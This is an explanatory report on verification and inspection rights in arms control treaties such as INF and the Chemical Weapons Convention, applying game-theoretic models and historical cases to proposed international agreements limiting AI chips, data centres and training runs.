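# Verifying Access and Inspection Rights in Arms Control and AI Agreements

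## What access and inspection rights are

An access right is a party's agreed entitlement to see a site, a record, a system or a person, within stated limits. States write access rights into arms control treaties so that each can check whether the others are complying, and researchers now propose similar rights for agreements that would limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Under nearly every such right, the inspector wonders whether the host is showing everything and whether what it shows is genuine, while the host worries about what the inspector will learn beyond whether it is complying.

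Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk from July 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they could watch the exits day and night but could not enter the plant, which still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage was much like that of the banned SS-20. The Soviet hosts confined the inspectors to about 2.5 acres. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the team's nurse recalled asking a full day ahead for permission to leave and always going out under escort.

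### The basic terms

Inspectors usually start with a *declaration*, a party's own statement of what it holds or does, and check it against what they find. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, has demanding declaration requirements. Each member must declare, among much else, any chemical weapons production facility it has had since 1 January 1946, according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections.

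*Monitoring* means collecting information about what a party does. *Verification* means judging, from monitoring and any other evidence, whether the party keeps the agreement. There can be a lot of monitoring and little verification, though people use the words interchangeably. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors when its cameras and seals record what happens at a declared plant. It verifies when it draws a conclusion about the state. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in one year the agency reached a conclusion for 185 of the 186 states with safeguards agreements (the agreements that let its inspectors in). The exception was North Korea, where the agency had done no safeguards work that year and so had nothing to judge from. The lack of a conclusion was not a finding that North Korea had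 broken its agreement.

*Unilateral monitoring* is observation without the permission or cooperation of the observed party, such as photographing a missile silo by satellite. Treaty negotiators call the equipment for it "national technical means". All other monitoring requires the host to grant access, and inspection agreements differ mostly in what access the host must give and how quickly.

A *routine inspection* is a scheduled or quota-based visit to a declared site. An IAEA inspector might visit a fuel plant to check that its reports match its records. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the standard agreement requires the agency to give at least 24 hours' notice if the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice otherwise. The agreement also allows the agency to make some of these visits without notice.

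Routine visits can miss violations because a state that cheats is unlikely to declare the site where it does so. The undeclared nuclear programme that Iraq had built alongside its declared one came to light in 1991. A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit, meant to address this gap, that a party requests because it suspects a violation. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request one at any facility on another member's territory, declared or not. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this right as a complement to the routine system. The host may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the inspectors reach its border.

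A host would find it hard to let inspectors go anywhere if they could also see everything. Under *managed access*, the host may shield secrets but must still help settle whether it is complying. The treaty annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a host to drape a cloth over a sensitive machine. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show that the machine is unrelated to the suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cloth.

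The cloth protects *collateral information*, which is anything an inspector learns other than whether the host is keeping the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the example of a military base. Inspectors who enter to confirm that it holds no prohibited weapons also learn how to attack it more effectively.

### Why a promise is not enough

A *commitment problem* arises when a party cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain because it will later gain by breaking it.

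States A and B each spend 10 a year on missiles, and because they match each other, neither gains anything by it. If both stop, each is 10 better off. Suppose, though, that A stops and B goes on building in secret. B still pays for its missiles, but it ends up stronger and can extract concessions worth 30 from A. If A notices in time, A starts building again, B gets no concessions, and both are back at zero. Write *p* for the chance that A notices in time. Then B can expect:

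- 10 from keeping the deal
- 30 × (1 − *p*) from breaking it

B does at least as well by keeping its word only if *p*, the chance that A catches it cheating, is at least two thirds, because 30 × (1 − *p*) is then no more than 10. If A's satellites and spies would catch one attempt in three, cheating is worth 20 to B. A can work this out too, so it does not sign, and both go on spending 10 a year on missiles that benefit neither.

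Even if B is sincere when it offers the deal, A has to worry about what B will want next year, and a promise does not change what B can expect to gain by cheating. If access lets inspectors raise *p* to 0.8, cheating is worth only 6, and B's promise becomes believable. An access right therefore helps the host too, because it gets the host a deal that nobody would otherwise offer. Coe and Vaynman make a related point when they ask why fear of secret cheating should prevent arms control at all. A state's resolve is hard for outsiders to observe, but its arming is not inherently so, because the state can let the other side look.

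The example leaves out several complications, such as repeated years, partial cheating, and punishments harsher than going back to zero. The most important omission is that A also has a promise it cannot easily make credible. A's inspectors may learn B's weak points, and A may then gain by exploiting them, so B has reason to doubt a promise not to. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to verify compliance can also reveal enough to endanger the inspected side.

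### Two parties and many

In a two-party agreement, each party is both host and guest, so a host that makes inspectors' lives difficult can expect the same treatment for its own people abroad. Almost every right under the INF Treaty was reciprocal. Soviet inspectors lived outside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, while American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk, and events at the two sites influenced each other, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The symmetry was imperfect, but close enough for each side to have something to withhold. Votkinsk was still producing missiles, whereas Magna had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II a year before the treaty took effect.

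Reciprocity of this kind does not scale. If every party may inspect every other, *n* parties need *n* × (*n* − 1) separate one-way rights, which is 2 for two parties, 20 for five and 90 for ten. The rights are also unequal in value. If one party has forty relevant sites and another has none, the second gives up nothing by agreeing to generous inspection terms, and the first has nothing to inspect in return if the second treats it badly.

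Many parties can do something that is awkward for two, which is to share an inspector. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors work for an international secretariat and may not take instructions from any government. Nobody from the accusing or the accused state may sit on a challenge inspection team. Five members then need five hosting arrangements instead of twenty, and a host has somewhat less reason to suspect that the person with the clipboard works for its rival's intelligence service. (Somewhat less, because the inspectors all come from member states.)

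In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for bilateral ones. This is an association in a small set, and several of the mechanisms come from the same treaty, so the tenfold ratio should not be taken too literally. The direction of the difference fits the arithmetic above. Having more parties makes a shared inspector possible but does not guarantee one, since multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors less than half the time.

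Clauses that protect unilateral monitoring are even more concentrated in bilateral treaties. States sometimes promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or not to hide things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses of the first kind and seven of the second, all in bilateral treaties.

The larger change is that a breach can lead members that complied to leave the deal. If B cheats on a two-party deal and A rearms in response, A's response affects the state that cheated. If the same happens in a five-party deal, C, D and E face two arming states even though they kept their word. The deal is then worth less to each of them, and they may leave it. Each member therefore needs assurance about four others. If each of the four would keep the deal with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest, the probability that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Verification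 that would satisfy a cautious government in a two-party deal may well not satisfy it in a five-party deal.

Each member would also rather leave it to another to accuse a neighbour, because the accuser bears the consequences while every member benefits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the violator had a great power as its patron. They cite no cases, but the incentive to avoid such accusations is clear. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly makes a breach every member's concern by having a council of member states review the inspectors' final report and giving every member a copy.

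### The AI vocabulary

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and the software that runs them. A *training run* is the computation that sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them in response to data. *Compute* is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip. Large runs take place in *data centres*, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips with the power and cooling they need. *Checkpoints* are copies of the model that the developer saves during a run. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models.

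A model's weights are valuable secrets because anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips, without paying for the training run. A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as good, and a thief could continue training from it. The training methods (which data to use, in what order, and how to keep thousands of chips working together) are worth more over time, because a rival who learns them can make its next model better or cheaper.

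This makes both of the original doubts more serious than they were at Votkinsk. The SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's, and an inspector with the right scanner could measure that through the wall of a canister. An AI model has no physical dimensions to measure. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. To find out whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. The monitor could also learn from these how quickly a state can mobilise compute and how a leading laboratory organises its work. As in the missile example, detection also has to come in time. If an inspector detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, there may be nothing left to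 prevent.

### What is in force

A treaty binds states, and an access right in a treaty belongs to someone other than the host state. Two large inspection systems of this kind are in force today: the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and the IAEA's safeguards agreements. The count of 186 states above for safeguards agreements dates from about 2022.

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have fared worse. Monitoring at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* by DTRA, the US defence agency that supplied the monitors. The treaty is no longer in force, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists it among several that the parties have abandoned. In 2023, Russia suspended its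 part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. New START expired in February 2026.

A company's voluntary commitment to give access is weaker than a treaty right. The company decides whom to admit and what to show them, and it can usually reverse those decisions. Some AI developers gave outside evaluators this kind of access in 2026, and the evaluators used it, but no treaty guarantees it.

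As of October 2026, international agreements with a right to inspect AI development exist only as proposals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China might check each other's chips, training runs and model tests. They think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but most other methods need years of research first. Daley analyses a hypothetical deal in which the same two countries would declare large training runs in advance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues outline a whole inspectorate.

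## Why parties refuse access

A state that wants a deal and intends to keep it can still have good reason to refuse inspectors access. Coe and Vaynman built a bargaining model to work out when this happens. Unlike the missile example, the model covers A's promise not to exploit the access as well as B's promise not to cheat.

### How the model works

A and B repeatedly divide something of value over infinitely many periods. A monitors, and B might arm. In each period, A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. "Conflict" means anything costly that A might do to protect its power relative to B, including sanctions, a matching build-up or an invasion. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept. If B rejects the offer, conflict follows and the game ends.

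If B accepts, it chooses in secret whether to spend money on new weapons. If the attempt succeeds, everyone knows at once, and A has to offer more from then on because B would do better in a war. If it fails, B must pay again to retry, and A may find out that B tried. Granting access makes A more likely to find out. It may also make A stronger and B weaker in a conflict, since inspectors can recruit sources or identify targets. Apart from B's secret choice, each side knows everything about the game, including how much the access would help A.

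Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and A would respond by offering less or by attacking. Hiding the weapons programme is not the reason, since A already knows that B is arming.

In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A pays for this with better offers. B will keep the bargain only if cheating pays no better. The *transparency condition* sets how much A must be able to see:

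δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W*ₙ − *V*ₚ)

- δ is what a payoff next period is worth relative to the same payoff now (less than 1).
- λ is the chance that one attempt at arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt.
- *k* is what one attempt costs B.
- *W*ₙ is what B can expect once it is newly armed.
- *V*ₚ is what B can expect after A catches and punishes it.
- *S* is the surplus from the deal, meaning the total value minus what A and B would each get if the deal collapsed.

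The right-hand side is B's gain from one secret attempt, which is the value of being armed rather than punished, times the chance of success, minus the cost. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. An attempt comes to light if it succeeds (λ) or if it fails and A detects it (τ(1 − λ)). B then forfeits the surplus, which is the most A can offer for compliance.

If A's satellites and spies already make τ high enough, the two can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, B has to grant access. If access had no side effects, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. Under perfect monitoring, A would see cheating as soon as it began and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. Signing would then put neither side at a military disadvantage, and both would save the cost of arming.

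Usually there are side effects, and then A has a promise of its own to keep. Write *X* for what A could get by attacking while B is open, *V*₀ for what B gets with no deal, and *T* for the total value. The *security condition* is:

*X* + [λ*W*ₙ + (1 − λ)*V*₀ − *k*/δ] ≤ *T*

The inspecting party must get at least as much from the deal as it could get by exploiting its access. Otherwise it will exploit the access. The inspected party must get at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If these two minimums add up to more than the total to be divided, no division satisfies both parties.

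More openness raises τ, which helps meet the transparency condition, but it also raises *X*, which makes the security condition harder to meet. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. When it is severe, A needs more openness than B can safely give. B then refuses because it cannot count on A to keep its side of the deal, even though B might well have kept its own. In a version of the model where both states can arm and monitor, a severe enough trade-off for either one rules out a deal.

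### A worked example

These numbers are made up for illustration. The total value is 10, with δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2 and *k* = 0.05. A cannot detect on its own whether B has armed. Conflict is worth 5 to A and 3 to B, so it destroys 2 of the 10. Once B has armed, conflict is worth 8 to B. Inspections that detect arming with probability τ also shift *m* × τ of the value of conflict from B to A, where *m* measures how damaging the collateral information is.

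Without a deal, these two parties end up in conflict. B could expect about 4.96 from arming in peace and A insists on at least 5, for a total of about 9.96, but only about 9.82 would be left to share after the expected cost of B's arming. The surplus from a deal is therefore 10 − 5 − 3 = 2.

With these values, the transparency condition becomes 0.36 + 1.44τ ≥ 0.85 + 0.18*m*τ, which gives a floor for τ. For the security condition, A needs 5 + *m*τ and B needs about 3.94, so *m*τ can be at most about 1.06, which gives a ceiling for τ.

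| *m* | Least openness A needs | Most openness B can allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | Yes, just |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.26 | No |

Suppose inspections would catch half of all attempts to cheat. At *m* = 1, B would gain 0.94 by cheating and lose 1.08, so it complies. At *m* = 2, the gain rises to 1.03, still slightly too little to make B cheat, and the secrets inspectors would learn are worth 1.0 to A, slightly too little to make A attack. At *m* = 4, B would cheat and A would attack. The range of workable deals disappears at an *m* of about 2.24.

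The floor rises with *m* because damaging access leaves A with less to offer B. The access improves A's option of attacking, so A must keep more of the 10 for itself. B's reward for complying and what B would have left after punishment both shrink, but B's prize for arming successfully stays at 8.

Inspections can also help without catching anyone. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, points out that inspectors take the cheapest places for a secret programme out of play, which makes cheating more expensive. If inspections in the example raised the cost of a secret attempt from 0.05 to 0.35, the floor at *m* = 4 would fall to 0.26 and just meet the ceiling. (The ceiling would not move, because B could throw the inspectors out first and arm at the old price.)

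### Iraq, 1990–2003

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its programmes in full and placed the burden of proof on Iraq. Inspectors from the IAEA and from a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the declarations and reported to the Council, which would then decide about sanctions.

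The United States could not rely on its own intelligence to do this job, because it had missed the extent of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme before the war. For years afterwards, Iraq also concealed most of its biological programme, and outsiders learned of this only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Coe and Vaynman argue that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have settled the matter, and they cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country at modest cost after the invasion. But the group worked in a country whose government the United States had just overthrown, so its search shows that thorough inspection was technically possible but is weak evidence of whether Saddam could have survived it.

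Saddam had reason to fear inspections. The United States was covertly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. American intelligence officers penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and inspectors would learn how his guards protected him. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for keeping Saddam alive. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

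That last fact is weaker evidence than it appears, because the office that guarded Saddam also hid the weapons programmes, and a regime with weapons to hide would have refused access to the same places. For part of the period, Iraq did have something to hide. The Belfer Center's announcement of *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, dates the secret destruction of the weapons to the summer of 1991. But Iraq concealed parts of its past programmes for years afterwards, and Coe and Vaynman put the suspension of the programmes as late as 1996, with plans to resume them once sanctions ended. Even in the late 1990s, when Saddam's refusals best fit the picture of an honest party, they fit it only loosely.

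Washington mostly took the refusals as proof of guilt. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*, written before the invasion, described more than seven years of obstruction, "all aimed at protecting the country's programs". The Foreign Service Journal (2010) recounts that by then inspectors had largely disarmed Iraq without convincing anyone outside it. It also reports that Saddam thought the Americans must already know the state of his programmes. His past obstruction had led only to continued sanctions and limited strikes. The model can't account for this misunderstanding because it assumes A knows exactly how much access would hurt B, so it explains Saddam's refusals better than it explains Washington's wrong conclusion.

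Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) argues instead that Iraqi leaders were not convinced that either further revelations or further denials would get the sanctions lifted, and that they had trouble making subordinates carry out their policy. This would help explain why officials still behaved as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Fear for the regime's safety does not explain well why officials would disobey the regime.

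Coe and Vaynman also make the bolder claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up completely and the 2003 war would not have happened. Whether the war would have been avoided depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into a security school, which points to weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which points to preserving and extending American dominance. Another post on Duck of Minerva takes the security view and argues that the main motive was to prevent Iraq's suspected nuclear programme from shifting the balance of power. If so, inspections that found nothing could have removed the motive, but if the hegemony school is right, they might have changed very little. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) noted two months before the invasion that Bush and Congress strongly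 backed regime change. Whichever school is right, Saddam could reasonably doubt that disarming would satisfy the United States.

### Warships, armies and aircraft

The period between the world wars is a cleaner comparison than Iraq because the same few governments agreed to limit one kind of weapon and failed to limit others. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) capped large warships without providing for inspections. The powers also discussed limits on air and land forces but never agreed on any.

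A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but the British Admiralty did not think they mattered much. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because a factory making commercial planes could soon make bombers and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. France wanted inspectors because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany would remain the weaker power.

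Britain refused inspections because its stocks of some war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The government was particularly worried about France. Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would incidentally have shown a friendly country how little that promise was worth. The United States had the more ordinary fear that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

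Coe and Vaynman also checked whether the powers were trying to limit only offensive weapons, and found little sign of this in the records. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

The weak point is their claim that inspections on land would have worked. They cite as evidence the Allied supervision of Germany after 1919, which British and French officials at the time thought effective. Keiger (2006) compares that supervision with UNSCOM and finds that the target state defied the inspectors in both cases. Neither inspectorate had enough intelligence of its own, both lasted barely seven years, and the victors quarrelled. If Keiger is right, inspections of armies and air forces might not have reassured France even if Britain had accepted them.

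### The INF negotiations

The missiles banned by the INF Treaty were carried on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. A ban therefore required inspectors, and the treaty almost failed because the parties disagreed about what inspectors could see.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the United States asked in the first round of talks (1980–83) for inspections at any time at nearly any missile-related site. Moscow refused because it expected the inspectors to study weapons that the treaty would still allow. In the second round (1985–87), Washington proposed the limited access later used at Votkinsk, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without exposing a permitted one. Both sides thought this risk tolerable and signed the treaty.

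American enthusiasm for broad inspection rights faded as a deal became likely. Officials began calling the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

The Soviet shift towards accepting inspection involved a dispute within the government. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", by which he meant weak and disorganised divisions. The political members outvoted him. The foreign minister, Shevardnadze, later wrote that resistance to inspection had basically been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". By 1987 the Soviet negotiator Vorontsov was offering to let inspectors inside the missile factories, while the Americans wanted them only at the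 gates. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs. In September 1987, verification topped the list of unsettled issues that Reagan's advisers reviewed with him, according to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*. The dispute continued almost until the signing in December, partly because the United States wanted to keep some of its own sites off limits.

The dates don't fit the two-round account perfectly. Coe and Vaynman place the demand in 1980–83 but cite a newspaper article from March 1987 for it, and several of the American warnings about intrusive inspections also date from 1987. The episode is still good evidence that fear of exposure shaped the final terms, but it is weaker evidence that this fear made the first round fail.

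The appendix also shows why observers should consider what was proposed before judging a refusal. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and Washington would gain the moral high ground. But Moscow accepted on-site inspections under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they posed no threat to its other military capabilities, so its refusals elsewhere were probably more than a matter of principle.

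### How far the cases go

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves and judged from the documents how severe each trade-off was. Work of this kind can show that the mechanism is real. Officials did weigh the two dangers against each other, often explicitly. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA called protecting American secrets and forcing Soviet disclosure "largely contradictory" objectives. Comparing warships with aircraft under the same governments in the same years also rules out explanations that would apply equally to both.

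Such cases cannot show how often the trade-off decides the outcome. The paper calculates that the arms races in its three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the failure to stop them comes from fear of inspectors. There is also no separate measure of how severe the trade-off was. The participants thought it severe when talks failed and mild when talks succeeded, and a sceptic could say that in 1987 they reassessed the risk because they had come to want a treaty.

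### Technologies that make refusal likelier

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs, with a ban on making it into weapons. Production happens slowly at a few large plants, but weapons work could be disguised as tests of ordinary explosives at any of many military bases. Inspectors enforcing a weapons ban would therefore have to visit far more places and would see more of the military at each one.

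*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, and *integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When a technology is hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely. When it is highly integrated, a close look also reveals other things, because the technology appears in other weapons, sits beside them on the same base, or contains a company's trade secrets.

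They classified 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which made 29 episodes in all.

| Easy to distinguish? | Highly integrated? | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | Agreements with varied monitoring |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections |
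| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| No | Yes | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

The paper calls the combination in the last row a "dead zone". The only agreement it identifies there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

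Limits on space weapons became harder to verify between the late 1960s and the late 1970s. In 1967 the superpowers could sign the Outer Space Treaty without any verification provisions, because satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three sets of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In the first, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 it was the United States that refused access, with the Reagan administration telling Congress that the disclosures involved in inspecting spacecraft could "create an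 unacceptable risk".

This is better evidence than a handful of hand-picked cases, since Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every modern weapon technology. But they did the classifying themselves, and five episodes are not many. The history of ballistic missiles shows how much room there is for interpretation. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, but limits succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the Soviet Union's decision to put its missiles in silos while its space rockets stayed on open launch pads, which made the two easy to tell apart. The two explanations are compatible, and Vaynman is an author of both, but the outcome alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

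Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones unless an inspector can examine their inner workings, and those inner workings will matter to many other products and weapons. They therefore suggest limiting how states use AI rather than what they build, and accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. This forecast goes beyond their evidence. They describe AI as an enabling technology, and their study left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, partly to avoid biasing the results in their own favour.

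### Other reasons to refuse

Many accounts of the Cold War blame the failure of arms control on domestic politics, particularly on hawks in Washington who considered no verification good enough. Coe and Vaynman reply that without the trade-off, the two governments could have adopted whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious faction wanted. This argument works only if each state acts as a single body with one interest in security. Akhromeev was protecting the army's reputation, and the political leadership overruled him when it decided that embarrassing the army would not endanger the country. Saddam was protecting himself, and in both cases whether access counted as dangerous depended on who was deciding.

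Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role in her later work. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. A state that is confident its enemy will cheat sees no point in signing. If a change of leadership makes the state less sure, it may sign, but only with intrusive monitoring. On this account, a state may accept a deal it once refused even though the secrets at stake have not changed.

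A state may also refuse because it expects to win the race. The Soviet Union had this reason to reject the 1964 freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state set on superiority should prefer a deal that reflects its advantage, because it would spend less than in a race. That holds when both sides agree about who is ahead, as they always do in the model. In the worked example, the two sides divide a total of 10. Conflict is worth 5 to A and 3 to B, which leaves 2 to share. If B wrongly believes that conflict would get it 6, the two sides together demand at least 11, and no inspection scheme, however safe, will produce an agreement.

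The oldest explanation is that the party refusing access has something to hide, as Iraq did in the early 1990s. But the United States also opposed inspections to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in 1991, even after the discovery of an enormous Soviet programme. Its main reason was to protect its own work on biological defence, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest parties rarely refuse. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is cheating, and that nine cheaters in ten would refuse access whatever the terms. If six honest parties in ten would also refuse because the access is dangerous, a refusal should raise A's estimate only to about 39 per cent. If A offers safer terms that only one honest party in ten would refuse, a refusal should raise it to about 79 per cent.

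## Choosing what to verify

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Khrushchev had proposed three. As Daley recounts, the talks on a full ban failed. The two governments were able to sign a treaty later that year because it left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

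Drafters of an AI agreement face a similar choice. "Neither side will build dangerous AI" is hard to verify, because two honest inspectors could examine the same model and disagree. "Nobody used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model this year" is either true or false, and a violation would leave evidence. It is also a narrower promise, since a model trained with less compute than the limit could still be dangerous, and one trained with more could be harmless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats writing technical rules that achieve the policy goal as an unsolved problem, separate from verification.

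They also show how much even a narrow promise requires inspectors to establish:

- The developer did what it declared.
- What it declared is allowed.
- The known data centres did nothing else on a large scale.
- There are no large hidden data centres.

A party that wants to cheat will pick whichever of these is easiest to get around. If inspectors would catch nine in ten violations of the first three but only three in ten hidden data centres, the whole system catches about three in ten. In the missile example, B stopped cheating only when the chance of detection reached two thirds.

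### Four things an agreement could limit

| What the agreement limits | Evidence | What else inspectors learn | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Satellite images, power use, serial numbers, factory records | How much computing a state has, and where | Hide small sites, smuggle chips, use old ones |
| Training runs above a compute threshold | Logs of chip use, power draw, network traffic, repeats of part of the run | Training methods, the pace of work, how fast a state can mobilise | Spread the run over many sites, disguise it as other work |
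| Model capabilities | Test results | What the model can do, and perhaps how to copy it | Submit a weaker model, improve it after the test |
| Safety practices | Documents, code, interviews | Plans, staff, security weaknesses | Conceal code, move the work to an unregistered organisation |

New chips are relatively easy to follow because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so an intelligence agency could probably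 do better.

Satellites can spot data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. The owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. If an owner is trying, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out even a site with 100,000 H100s, though it would be difficult to conceal.

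A list of data centres reveals relatively little. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But such a list doesn't show what the chips are doing, which is why many proposals also limit training runs.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the largest models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the lowest limit would have banned the training of models that already existed.

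The threshold also determines how small a hidden site inspectors must be able to find. The smallest site that satellites reliably detect has about 10,000 H100s. Each H100 does at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a site of that size running at 40 per cent of peak speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but need eight years to reach 10²⁷.

A developer could show that it stayed under a limit by listing every job its chips ran, letting inspectors check the list, and showing that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. But the list describes the developer's most valuable work. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, developers would declare model weights, training data and code, so the checking would have to happen inside equipment that keeps these secret.

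Scher and Thiergart describe a less revealing option, which is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables and check that nobody changed them, but would not need to see any code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording the traffic on the cables between a data centre's clusters and the outside world.

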